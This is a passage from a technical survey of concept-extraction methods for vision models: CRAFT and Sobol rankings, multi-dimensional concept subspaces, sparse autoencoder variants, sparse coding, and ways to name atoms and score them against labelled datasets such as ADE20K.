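4. If a concept is hard to understand, take the 10 per cent of crops with the highest weights for it and factorise their activations at an earlier layer.
5. Rank the concepts with Sobol indices, a measure of how much each input to a calculation affects its output.

The fourth step is there because a classifier's last layers tend to merge everything that belongs to one class. In a test, 73 volunteers judged that a crop fitted the narrower concept better than the parent concept in about three quarters of their answers. Spotting a crop that didn't belong was only slightly easier with the narrower concepts, and the gain was statistically significant for lay people but not for machine-learning experts.

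CRAFT can explain mistakes because it selects images by the model's prediction. For example, when a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", the two most influential concepts were dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear while clearing snow.

To compute a Sobol index, CRAFT multiplies each concept's weight by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and runs the rest of the network. After many repetitions, the index for concept *i* is

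*S*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | all multipliers except *i*)] / Var(*Y*)

where *Y* is the class score. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when only concept *i*'s multiplier is free to change. It includes the concept's interactions with others.

The three rankings can differ. Suppose the four patches above make up one photograph and the class "bus" has the weights (0, 1, 1), with *b* equal to zero. The average weights are 1 for the eye and 0.5 for the wheel. Their ICE importances are 1 and 4, so they contribute 1 and 2 to a class score of 3. Both directions raise the score for every image, so both have the maximum TCAV score of 1. The Sobol indices are 0.2 and 0.8, in proportion to the squares of the contributions. The TCAV score therefore doesn't reflect how large an effect is. Sobol indices do, but they leave out its sign, so a concept that counts strongly against "bus" would rank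 as highly as one that counts equally strongly for it.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues brought these rankings into their framework too, by treating importance as a code's effect on the network's output. They proved that several simple measures give the best order for removing concepts one by one when only a linear layer follows. One of these measures multiplies each weight by the slope of the class score, which gives the contributions of 1 and 2 in the example. They also compared the decompositions on three convolutional networks and favoured NMF as a compromise. On ResNet-50, NMF's relative error was 0.57, against 0.54 for PCA and 0.66 for k-means.

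Neither this comparison nor the original experiments with the three methods tested a ViT. A ViT's tokens contain negative numbers, so semi-NMF or k-means has to replace NMF. The rankings also need a class score, which a self-supervised backbone such as DINOv3 doesn't have until someone adds a classifier. Without a classifier, a user can still extract concepts but must rank them another way, for example by how often they occur.

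### Concepts as subspaces

The methods so far represent a concept as one vector. But a wheel seen from the side may produce a different activation from one seen at an angle, and a dictionary of single directions may list them as separate concepts. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, instead define a concept as a subspace, meaning all the weighted combinations of several vectors. MCD finds these subspaces as follows:

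1. Express each activation as a combination of as few other activations as possible. Activations from the same subspace can rebuild one another with few terms, so the combinations link those that belong together. A clustering algorithm then divides the linked activations into groups.
2. Apply PCA to each group and keep as many directions as an estimate of the group's dimension suggests. These directions define the concept.
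3. Split each new activation into one component per concept, plus a remainder at right angles to all of them.

The length of a component measures how strongly the concept is present at that position. Multiplying the component by the class weights gives the concept's contribution to the class score. The contributions, including the remainder's, add up exactly to the class score without its constant term.

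MCD's completeness score measures how much of the class weights the concepts cover. If **w**⊥ is the part of **w** at right angles to every concept, then

*η* = 1 − |**w**⊥|² / |**w**|²

A score of 1 means that the class weights lie entirely in the span of the concepts, and 0 means that they have no component along any concept. In the bus example, the direction at right angles to both atoms is (−3, −2, 6). The class weights have a squared length of 2, and their component in that direction has a squared length of 16/49, so *η* is about 0.84. Yet the eye and the wheel account for the whole class score of 3, because none of the patches has a component in that direction. Completeness depends on the classifier's weights, so it can understate how well the concepts explain the classifier's behaviour on real images.

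A single subspace with as many dimensions as the activations would also have a completeness of 1 while explaining nothing, so completeness is informative only alongside the number and size of the concepts. On one version of ResNet-50, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts per class to reach a completeness of 0.5, while PCA needed 146.7 single directions. But the MCD concepts had an average of 44 dimensions each. That amounts to roughly 210 stored vectors per class, so MCD gives people fewer concepts to inspect but doesn't reduce the number of stored weights.

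Superposition is a harder problem for MCD. Each activation has only one possible split if the dimensions of all the concepts add up to no more than the number of dimensions in the activation. Superposition breaks this condition, as in the earlier example of eye, wheel and stripes.

Vielhaben and colleagues note that the concept maps work at any layer, but exact contributions require a model that ends with averaging and a linear layer. Swin and some plain ViTs meet this condition. A ViT that classifies from its class token doesn't, because concepts found in its patch tokens don't add up to the class score.

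### Where these methods still serve

Clustering and factorisation remain a good choice when a few concepts are enough. For ViT-S, 25 atoms need 25 × 384 = 9,600 weights, while a wide sparse autoencoder needs millions. K-means and PCA compute codes directly from the atoms. NMF and semi-NMF solve a small optimisation problem for each new activation, which takes more computing time but no extra weights.

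These methods can also work with little data. ACE, for example, uses 50 images per class, although Fel, Picard and colleagues warn that very scarce data may make CRAFT's concepts worse. Little data can be enough for narrow tasks with a few well-defined classes. *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification* (2024), for instance, describes using ACE on one plant disease at a time. ACE was still in use in 2025, when *FastCAV* presented a faster way to compute its concept directions.

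The savings shrink as the number of classes grows. Ten atoms for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes make 10,000 atoms, or 3.84 million weights with ViT-S. The wheels of buses, cars and bicycles may also each appear as a separate concept. One shared dictionary would avoid this repetition, but it would need many more atoms than a dictionary for a single class.

Adding atoms to these methods isn't enough to produce a good shared dictionary. PCA can have no more atoms than the activation has dimensions. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) uses sparse autoencoders instead, partly for this reason. NMF can have more atoms, but with *d* atoms it can already rebuild every non-negative activation perfectly by using the individual neurons as its atoms. Semi-NMF can do the same for any activation with 2*d* atoms, a positive and a negative one for each neuron. In ViT-S, those 768 atoms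 would give no reconstruction error but no information beyond the neurons themselves. A wider dictionary therefore needs the further constraint that only a few atoms can be active at once.

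## Finding concepts with sparse autoencoders and sparse coding

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) imposes this constraint. It factorises the activation table into codes and atoms, but a small network computes the codes, and training pushes most entries in the codes to zero. The dictionary can then have many more atoms than the activation has dimensions. The SAE trains on small batches, so the table can have hundreds of millions of rows.

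### The equations and a training recipe

For an activation **x**, the standard SAE that Beattie and colleagues trained on DINOv3 computes

**h** = *E* (**x** − **b**) + **c**  
**f** = ReLU(**h**)  
**x̂** = *D* **f** + **b**

The encoder matrix *E* has one row per atom and gives each atom a score. The numbers in **c** act as thresholds, and ReLU keeps only the positive scores as the code **f**. The columns of the decoder matrix *D* are the atoms, and **b** is a shared offset, so the atoms don't have to represent what all activations have in common. Training adjusts all four to minimise

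‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the weights in the code. The aim is to reduce L0, the number of active atoms, but gradient descent can't minimize L0 directly because the count doesn't change when an active weight changes slightly. L1 pushes every active weight towards zero. The atoms need a fixed length, normally one. Otherwise the network could halve every weight and double the length of every atom, which would halve the penalty without making the codes any sparser.

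Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, give a full set of working settings for two ViT-B backbones, CLIP and DINOv2:

1. Collect class and patch tokens from the penultimate layer for ImageNet's training photographs.
2. Choose a width and a target L0. They tried 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 atoms, with about 32, 64 and 128 active.
3. Go through the photographs once in batches of 128, which takes about 10,000 updates. Raise the learning rate to 0.0003 over the first 500 updates and then hold it there.
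4. Repeat with different values of *λ* and keep a run whose L0 is within 15 per cent of the target.
5. Count the dead atoms, which are active on fewer than one activation in a million, and the near-duplicates.
6. Train again with other random seeds.

Low error doesn't guarantee a code that people can read. The standard SAE that Beattie and colleagues selected for ViT-L left 17 per cent of the variance unexplained, but used an average of 379 atoms per patch. That is 2 per cent of the dictionary, but it equals more than a third of the number of dimensions in the activation (1,024). PCA left more variance unexplained but used 256 atoms, so this comparison doesn't show that the SAE is better at equal sparsity. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared methods at equal sparsity on four vision backbones, including a ConvNeXt, and found that SAEs had lower error than semi-NMF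 and a related method.

### One activation, several codes

Suppose a dictionary has three atoms: "wheel" at (1, 0), "windscreen" at (0, 1) and "car" at (0.707, 0.707). The activation is (1, 1). All of these codes rebuild it exactly:

| Wheel, windscreen, car | Active atoms (L0) | Sum of weights (L1) | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
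| 0.5, 0.5, 0.71 | 3 | 1.71 | 1 |

The L0 and L1 penalties are both lowest for the code that uses only the car atom. A penalty on squared weights, common elsewhere in machine learning, is the same for the first two codes and lower for the third, which uses every atom. Without a penalty, all three codes score equally, as do the infinitely many blends of the first two.

This happens because the car atom is a combination of the wheel and windscreen atoms. Whenever a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, some atoms are combinations of others, and swapping them for those others leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The preference for "car" reflects the sparsity penalty and may not reflect the backbone, which might compute wheels and windscreens separately and never combine them.

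Sparsity doesn't always determine which code is chosen either. The activation (2, 1) can be written as two wheels plus one windscreen, or as one wheel plus 1.41 cars. Both codes have two active atoms, so their L0 is the same. The second has the lower L1 norm, 2.41 against 3, so minimizing L1 selects it.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) builds on a classical guarantee for such cases. A code with *k* active atoms is the only code for its vector with *k* or fewer active atoms if the cosine similarity between any two atoms, ignoring its sign, is below 1/(2*k* − 1). Here the highest similarity is 0.707, which is below the limit of 1 for one atom but above the limit of ⅓ for two, so the guarantee covers only one-atom codes. Wide dictionaries can meet this condition only for small *k*. With 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, some pair must have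 a similarity of at least 0.036, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active atoms. Codes with 64 active atoms may still be unique in practice, but this result doesn't guarantee it.

### TopK, Matryoshka and archetypal SAEs

The L1 penalty controls sparsity only indirectly, so the number of active atoms varies between activations. It also shrinks the weights of atoms that belong in the code. A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 in advance, but a patch of clear sky gets as many atoms as a patch of crowded street. BatchTopK selects atoms across a whole batch, so *k* becomes an average and complicated patches can use more than *k* atoms. Atoms that are never selected receive no training signal and may die. To prevent this in their TopK models, Choi and colleagues added a loss that uses inactive atoms to reconstruct what the active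 ones missed.

Feature splitting is a different fault. As a dictionary grows, a general atom such as "dog" may give way to separate atoms for terriers, retrievers and puppies, and no atom for dogs in general remains. Sparsity encourages this, because one specific atom is cheaper than a general atom plus a detail. A Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, makes the first atoms in the dictionary useful without the later ones. Beattie and colleagues sampled ten cut-off points *m* at each training step and added up the errors:

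Σₘ ‖**x** − **x̂**(first *m* atoms)‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

Suppose the cut-off leaves only one atom of the three-atom dictionary to rebuild (2, 1). The squared error is 0.5 with "car", 1 with "wheel" and 4 with "windscreen", so "car" should come first. General atoms tend to move ahead of specific ones, much as PCA orders its directions. After training, the network works like any other SAE. On ViT-L, a Matryoshka version with TopK and 64 active atoms left 21 per cent of the variance unexplained, only slightly more than the standard SAE with 379 active atoms.

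Archetypal SAEs are designed to learn atoms that change less between training runs. Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained the same TopK SAE on DINOv2 several times, changing only the random seed. After the best possible matching, the atoms of two runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Archetypal SAEs require each atom to be a weighted average of real activations, a rule taken from archetypal analysis, which keeps atoms out of parts of the space with no data. A relaxed version allows small departures from the rule, which brings the reconstruction error back to the level of other SAEs. However, Choi and colleagues couldn't get stable results from archetypal SAEs under their own settings and left them out of their comparison.

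Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the largest vision example in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They fitted 32,000 atoms to DINOv2's base model, with 8 active per token, in 50 passes over 1.4 million ImageNet images. Averaging over every token would be impractical, so they first summarised the tokens as 128,000 k-means centres and built each atom as a weighted average of those centres. The dictionary explained more than 88 per cent of the variance. The method is poorly suited to limited training resources because a full table of averaging weights has about 4.1 billion entries. However, a user needs to keep only the finished atoms and the encoder.

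### Linking patches to whole images

All these SAEs treat each token separately, so they can find "wheel" in a patch and "street" in a class token without showing any connection between them. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) train one dictionary for patches and another for whole images, then learn a table of links between them. Using separate dictionaries also avoids having to fit class and patch tokens with the same atoms.

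If **z** is the image's code and **p** the pooled codes of its patches, the link table *C* and an offset **q** should satisfy

**z** ≈ ReLU(*C* **p** + **q**)

The entries of *C* are zero or positive, and most are zero, so each image-level concept depends on a few local ones. Training has three stages:

1. Train the two SAEs separately.
2. Freeze both and fit *C*, so that the patch codes predict the image code and the predicted code can still rebuild the image's activation.
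3. Alternate between adjusting the patch SAE to suit the links and adjusting the links to suit the patch SAE.

Training everything at once would mean fitting the links to two dictionaries that were still changing. On CLIP's ViT-B, the patch dictionary had 8,192 atoms and the image dictionary had 2,048, giving about 16.8 million possible links. Benou and Riklin Raviv compared the learned links with a known list of which parts belong to 11 kinds of object, such as a bird's wing and tail. The learned links scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missing and false links, while links based on how often atoms occur together scored 0.71. The third stage raised the share of true links found from 0.68 to 0.89.

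The test used labels to pick the atom that best matched each part and each kind of object, so it doesn't show that the other links are equally good. Flaws in the dictionaries also affect the links. If a patch atom responds to both wheels and windows, its links mix the two.

### Solving for each code separately

An SAE computes a code in one pass, and for some dictionaries no standard encoder can find the sparsest code for every input. In the example, the sparsest code for (2, 0) uses only the wheel atom, the one for (0, 2) only the windscreen atom, and the one for (1, 1) only the car atom. Before ReLU, the score for "car" is a linear function plus a constant, so its value at (1, 1), halfway between the other two points, is the average of its values at those points. To leave the car atom out of the codes for (2, 0) and (0, 2), the encoder must give "car" a score of zero or less at both, so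 the score can't be positive at (1, 1), where the car atom is needed.

TopK can solve this case because it keeps only the *k* largest activations. With *k* = 1 and encoder rows equal to the atoms, it selects "car" at (1, 1) and "wheel" at (2, 0), each with the right weight. But (2, 1) needs two atoms, and with *k* = 2 the same encoder gives "car" and "wheel" weights of 2.12 and 2 instead of 1.41 and 1.

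The shortfall of a one-pass code is called the amortisation gap. Choi and colleagues measured it on artificial activations with known atoms and codes. For a standard SAE with 3,072 atoms, keeping the dictionary and solving for each code afresh raised the correlation with the true codes from 0.83 to 0.98. For a TopK SAE with 12,288 atoms, the correlation stayed at 0.02 because the dictionary was wrong. Solving for better codes after training doesn't correct the dictionary, which is an argument for using better codes during training.

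Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Solve for the code **a** that minimises ½‖**x** − *D* **a** − **b**‖² + *λ* Σ *a*ᵢ with no negative weights, using 30 steps of an algorithm called FISTA.
2. Refit the weights. Keep the atoms that are now active and adjust their weights without the penalty, for five steps in the CLIP cost measurements and up to 30 in other experiments.
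3. For each active atom, find the most similar atom that is active on the same activation. If their cosine similarity exceeds a set margin, add a penalty that grows with the excess.
4. Hold the codes fixed, update *D* and **b** to reduce the reconstruction error and the similarity penalty, and rescale every atom to length one.

A FISTA step starts from a point **y**, which is the current code plus some momentum from the previous move, and computes

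**a** ← max(0, **y** − *η* *D*ᵀ(*D* **y** + **b** − **x**) − *ηλ*)

The middle term reduces the reconstruction error, the last term subtracts the same small amount from every weight, and the maximum sets negative weights to zero. The step size *η* is one divided by the square of the largest singular value of *D*, so *η* is ½ for the three atoms.

For the activation (1, 1), with *λ* = 0.2 and **b** = 0, the first step gives wheel, windscreen and car weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.61. All three atoms are active, as they might be after one pass through an encoder. Later steps shift weight to "car", and by the twelfth step the other two weights are zero. The car weight settles at 1.21, too low by exactly *λ*. Five refitting steps raise it to 1.41.

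The similarity penalty doesn't apply here because only one atom is active. "Car" and "wheel" can therefore both stay in the dictionary despite their similarity of 0.707, provided they rarely appear in the same code. A penalty on every similar pair would make them less similar even if they never appeared together.

Refitting and the similarity penalty both reduce near-duplicate atoms. On CLIP with 12,288 atoms, sparse coding alone produced about 9,270 near-duplicates. Refitting reduced them to 5,564, and adding the similarity penalty left one. Refitting also revived all 9,767 atoms that sparse coding alone had left dead on a small language model.

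On average, ConSDL's atoms also recurred more reliably across training runs than those of six kinds of SAE. But with 12,288 atoms, finding the code for one CLIP token took about 8 microseconds on an H100 (a data-centre graphics processor), compared with 0.14 microseconds for a standard SAE, and training took nearly 12 times as long per token. ConSDL has no encoder, so it stores about half as many weights as an SAE of the same width. This could suit a device with little memory when slower results are acceptable.

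It also splits concepts more readily. Choi and colleagues found one atom for golden retrievers in a CLIP dictionary of 3,072 atoms. In a dictionary of 12,288, they found six related atoms, for things such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Standard and TopK SAEs kept almost the same retriever atom at both widths. The six atoms had similarities of only about 0.5 with one another and were active on partly different images, so they aren't duplicates. This detail may be useful for studying dog breeds, but someone with room for only 500 atoms would probably prefer a single retriever atom. The larger dictionary also had four times as many active atoms per token, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of width from that of L0.

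### Are concepts directions?

Everything so far in this section assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large, nearly orthogonal set. The DINOv2 dictionary in *Into the Rabbit Hull* only partly fits this hypothesis. Most pairs of atoms were close to orthogonal, but more pairs were strongly aligned than in a random dictionary. Some atoms pointed in almost opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts. Three atoms were active across the whole dataset and encoded left, right and bottom positions. The patch tokens of a single image formed a smooth, low-dimensional set, even after the researchers removed position information.

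Fel, Wang and colleagues therefore propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It divides reference points, called archetypes, into groups, for instance one for animals, one for colours and one for textures. A token draws on a few groups, takes a weighted average within each, and adds the results:

**x** = Σ (over active groups *i*) Σⱼ *z*ᵢⱼ **a**ᵢⱼ, with *z*ᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ *z*ᵢⱼ = 1 in each group

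A patch of a rabbit might be near "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures. The possible averages of one group's archetypes fill a region with those archetypes at its corners, and adding the regions for all the groups gives a Minkowski sum. In this account, a token can't be more rabbit-like than the rabbit archetype, whereas an SAE weight can grow without limit. If this account is right, pushing an activation far enough along an atom's direction produces something the backbone would never compute.

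The theoretical argument comes from attention. Each head takes a weighted average of value vectors, and each layer adds up the outputs of several parallel heads, which gives a Minkowski sum by construction. However, the value vectors change with every image, whereas a dictionary of concepts needs fixed archetypes, and the residual stream also contains MLP outputs.

The experiments give the idea some support. Straight lines between two tokens soon left the region where real tokens lie, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. Archetypal analysis with about ten archetypes per image also reconstructed the tokens at least as well as the SAE. This is less surprising if the archetypes can be fitted to each image separately, since the SAE must use one dictionary for all images. Fel, Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say that other geometries could produce the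 same patterns. The version they published in 2026 presents the idea as a working hypothesis.

The hypothesis would not make concepts easier to identify either. A regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of two triangles, but also of three line segments, so activations that fill a hexagon could come from two groups of three archetypes or three groups of two. Fel, Wang and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general when only one layer's activations are available, and suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to resolve it.

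Rocchi and colleagues define a dictionary's concept cone as the set of all sums of its atoms with weights of zero or more. It follows directly from the equations that this cone contains everything a dictionary with non-negative weights can represent. In the three-atom example, the cone is the quarter of the plane where both numbers are zero or positive. Removing the car atom leaves it unchanged, so the cone shows which activations a dictionary can rebuild but not which atoms are the real concepts. A large cone doesn't by itself mean that a dictionary is good. When random directions outnumber the dimensions by much more than two to one, their cone almost always fills the whole space. In Rocchi and colleagues' tests, untrained SAEs covered more of the directions of human-labelled concepts than trained ones did.

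A third view is that some concepts are curved surfaces, or manifolds. The most direct evidence comes from language models. Bhalla and colleagues found that days of the week, temperatures and colours lie along curves in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and that moving an activation along such a curve changed the model's answers smoothly. For vision, in *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) defined concepts as manifolds of any shape in four ViT-B backbones. They compressed the activations with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbours together, and took dense clusters as concepts. In a sanity check, these concepts worked better than linear ones for comparing representations. This supports defining concepts as manifolds for that purpose, but the method assumes that concepts are manifolds and doesn't test whether the backbone uses them.

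A linear dictionary can still represent a curved concept. If the orientation of a stripe runs around a circle in a plane, three atoms 120 degrees apart can rebuild every point on the circle exactly, with at most two active at a time. The same three arrows stood for eye, wheel and stripes in the example of superposition, so we can't tell from the atoms alone whether they represent three concepts or one. We can tell from the activations, which would cluster along the arrows if the features were separate and sparse, but fill the space between them if the concept were circular.

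If only one atom may be active, the dictionary has to tile the circle instead. With 12 evenly spaced atoms, the worst-placed orientation loses 6.7 per cent of its squared length, and with 36 atoms it loses less than 1 per cent. Tiling keeps the codes sparse but uses many atoms, which is a problem in a small dictionary. It may also explain why some atoms are unstable, because rotating all 12 atoms by a few degrees gives an equally good dictionary.

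In artificial data with known manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs represented each manifold with a compact set of atoms only at intermediate sparsity. When fewer atoms were active, the manifold was split across unrelated groups, and when more were active, many redundant atoms responded to the same point. SAEs trained on real activations tended towards a mixture of compact sets and tiles. The researchers therefore interpret atoms in groups, which they find by fitting a statistical model to the pattern of which atoms are active together and which exclude one another. On the artificial data, this recovered the correct groups without labels. Grouping atoms only by similar direction was unreliable, because tiles on opposite sides of a circle belong to the same concept but point in opposite directions.

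## Naming concepts and scoring them against labels

A finished dictionary is a list of numbered vectors, called atoms. In a dictionary that Beattie and colleagues trained on photographs of butterflies, atom 1,662 responds to the fringe of the hindwing. Nobody could tell that from the vector alone, so someone has to name the atoms and then check that the names fit.

### Giving an atom a name

The simplest way to name an atom is to look at the images that activate it most, with the active patches highlighted, and describe what they have in common. These images show only the atom's strongest responses, and its weaker ones may be to something else, so it helps to include images from the middle of its activation range.

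It is also easy to name an atom after an object when the atom responds to the object's setting. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, looked for the atom that best matched the label "sports ball" in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The four images that activated it most all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball, so "tennis" would be a better name. In a set of bird photographs, the atoms that best matched "orange upperparts" responded most strongly to orange birds, but three of the top four had the colour on their underparts.

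CLIP can supply candidate names automatically because it turns text and images into vectors in a shared space. Discover-then-Name, by Rao and colleagues, compares each atom with the vectors for a long list of words and uses the closest word as the name. This takes very little compute, but it works directly only for dictionaries trained on CLIP's final output. For an atom from DINOv3, one can instead run its top images through CLIP and compare the resulting vectors with those of the words.

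Some word is always closest to a concept, even if none fits, and right names score only slightly higher than wrong ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) found an average CLIP similarity of 0.283 between ImageNet images and their own class names, and 0.185 for random pairs, with standard deviations of about 0.03. If the scores of wrong words are normally distributed with that spread, about five words in a list of 20,000 will match an image at least as well as the average correct name does.

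A vision-language model, which takes images and text and writes text, can name atoms without a word list. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) gave GPT-4o the top images for each atom, with masks showing where the atom was active, and had it write a short description. Such descriptions can be less specific than the atoms they name. In a related test, two other models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA-NeXT, captioned images and often reduced "dotted pattern" to "pattern". On a dataset of textures, the best single atom for each texture detected it with an average F1 score of 0.57, compared with 0.38 and 0.40 for the captions. (F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases detected.)

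The masks cause errors too. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) point out in *CBM-Bench* that the region a model describes depends on the cutoff used to draw the mask. A low cutoff may include the road under a wheel, and a high one may leave only part of the tyre.

### Scores that use labels

ADE20K has masks that assign the pixels of each scene to classes such as wall, bed and car. After labeling each patch from these masks, one can compare the patches where an atom is active with those in a class. Beattie and colleagues used several scores, one of which needs no labels.

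That one is the reconstruction error, the share of the variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained. With **x̄** as the average activation, it is

Σ ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² / Σ ‖**x** − **x̄**‖²

Probe *R* measures how well a single atom predicts a class. For every pair of atom and class, a logistic regression estimates from the atom's weight alone whether a patch belongs to the class. If *L* is the loss for the best atom and *L*₀ is the loss when one knows only how common the class is, then

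*R* = 1 − *L*/*L*₀

A score of 0 means that no atom helps, and 1 means perfect prediction.

Average precision (AP) measures how well the best atom ranks patches. Suppose the three patches that show a bed rank first, second and fourth. The precision at those ranks is 1, 1 and ¾, so the AP is their average, 0.92. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average AP over all classes.

Coverage is the share of classes whose best atom has an AP of at least 0.3. If five classes have APs of 0.92, 0.41, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.05, three of them reach the threshold, so coverage is 3/5 = 0.6. The mAP is 0.36.

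Purity@16 starts from the atom instead of the class. It takes the 16 patches that activate the atom most strongly and measures the share that have the most common label. Suppose 15 of these patches show wheels and one shows a road. If eight of the wheel patches are labeled "car", four "bus" and three "bicycle", the purity is 8/16 = 0.5, even though the atom detects wheels well, because ADE20K's 150 standard classes include vehicles but not wheels.

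### Rediscovering the classes of ADE20K

Beattie and colleagues trained each dictionary on patch tokens that DINOv3's ViT-L computed for ImageNet photographs, and scored it on ADE20K. These were the results:

| Method | Unexplained variance, ImageNet | Unexplained variance, ADE20K | Active atoms per patch | Probe *R* | mAP | Purity@16 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.508 | 0.618 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.795 | 0.026 |
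| PCA | 0.288 | 0.352 | 256 | 0.259 | 0.093 | 0.612 | 0.079 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.298 | 0.363 | 256 | 0.209 | 0.088 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.166 | 0.211 | 379 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.748 | 0.264 |
| Matryoshka TopK SAE | 0.207 | 0.274 | 64 | 0.479 | 0.389 | 0.788 | 0.576 |

Beattie and colleagues count 151 classes, so the coverage figures correspond to about 4 classes for k-means, 12 for PCA and semi-NMF, 40 for the ReLU SAE and 87 for the Matryoshka TopK SAE. These figures are for ViT-L, and smaller DINOv3 models generally scored lower.

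Reconstruction error predicts mAP poorly in these results. The Matryoshka TopK SAE reconstructed activations slightly worse than the ReLU SAE but had a much higher mAP. A Matryoshka SAE without TopK left 59 per cent of the variance on ImageNet unexplained, more than k-means, yet its mAP was 0.319. The same is true across backbones. A dictionary for Perception Encoder, a model trained on images and text, left only 12 per cent unexplained but had an mAP of 0.110.

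K-means had higher purity than the ReLU SAE but the lowest coverage. Beattie and colleagues don't explain this, but it follows from the definitions. ADE20K's 2,000 validation images have 512,000 patches, so each of the 16,384 clusters contains an average of 31. Patches in such a small cluster look much alike, and 16 of them will often have the same label. But a class that makes up 1 per cent of the patches has 5,120 of them, so a cluster of 31 correct patches contains only 0.6 per cent of the class and has an AP of less than 0.02. To reach an AP of 0.3, a cluster has to contain roughly 30 per cent of a class, which an average cluster can do only if the class has about 100 patches or fewer.

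An SAE atom can respond to far more of a class because each patch activates many atoms. With 379 of 16,384 atoms active per patch, the average atom of the ReLU SAE is active on nearly 12,000 of the 512,000 patches. The broader atoms are less pure but more useful for finding all the beds in a collection. The best k-means cluster for "person" responded to roads. This may be because a logistic regression can give a cluster a negative weight, so a cluster that indicates the absence of people can count as the best predictor.

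For each class, PCA offered 256 candidate atoms and the SAEs offered 16,384, so the SAEs had more chances to find a match by luck. But k-means also offered 16,384 and did worst, so the number of atoms alone can't explain the SAEs' advantage.

ADE20K scores are hard to compare across studies. Choi and Lim report an average AP of 0.399 for an SAE on CLIP's ViT-L, close to the best DINOv3 result, but the two studies process activations differently and use different rules to choose the best atom for a class. The comparison within Choi and Lim's study is more informative. The SAE scored higher than attention maps from LLaVA-NeXT (0.302) and BLIP-2 (0.098). It was weaker on small objects because its maps had a resolution of only 16 × 16.

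### Rare parts in FishVista

Beattie and colleagues used FishVista to test whether the approach works in a specialised field. They trained Matryoshka TopK SAEs on DINOv3 activations for 56,300 images of fish, then scored the SAEs on 4,600 other images in which annotators had marked ten body parts. The mAP was 0.543, and seven of the ten parts reached the coverage threshold. Parts that occupied more patches generally had a higher AP, and rare parts were much harder to recover.

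This is expected because a rare part contributes little to the reconstruction error, so giving it an atom reduces that error only slightly. Small parts such as eyes also share patches with their surroundings.

But some of the difference may come from the score itself. Suppose an atom is active on 90 per cent of the patches that show a part and on 1 per cent of all other patches. If the part occupies 10 per cent of the patches, 91 per cent of the atom's detections are correct. If it occupies 0.1 per cent, only 8 per cent are correct, although the atom separates the two kinds of patch equally well. Reporting recall and the rate of false detections separately is therefore useful when the rare parts matter most. Beattie and colleagues suggest collecting more data or sampling the rare structures more heavily.

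### Scores that need no labels

The Monosemanticity Score, which Pach and colleagues introduced, replaces labels with a second image model. It measures how similar an atom's images look to that model, giving more weight to images that activate the atom strongly. If *aₙ* is the atom's activation on image *n*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *sₙₘ* is the similarity of images *n* and *m*, then

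Score = Σ *aₙaₘsₙₘ* / Σ *aₙaₘ*

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. (The paper prints the number of pairs as the denominator, but describes a weighted average. Only the weighted average can produce the scores of 1.00 that it reports, because rescaling gives at least one image an activation of 0.) Suppose an atom has an activation of 1 on two photographs of parrots and 0.2 on one of a ruler. If the parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler, the score is 0.94/1.4, or 0.67.

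On class tokens from CLIP's ViT-L, the best single neuron scored 0.01, while the best atom of an SAE with no more atoms than dimensions scored at least 0.57. The score matched people's choices in 79 per cent of comparisons. However, an atom active on just two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1, so a high score may only mean that the atom is very narrow.

The score is less suitable for patch tokens because it compares whole images. A wheel atom may be active in photographs of streets, farms and showrooms, which look quite different overall. The scoring model should also differ from the backbone, since using DINOv2 to score its own atoms, for example, would be partly circular. Pach and colleagues used DINOv2 to score atoms from CLIP.

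CBM-Bench evaluates concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that must base their predictions on a layer of concepts. Its Visual Polysemanticity Score is the share of concepts that count as polysemantic, so lower is better. For each concept, Alshami and colleagues take the 15 images that activate it most and average DINOv2's features over only the parts of each image that the concept responds to. They then divide the 15 averages into two to six clusters and count the concept as polysemantic if the clusters are clearly separate.

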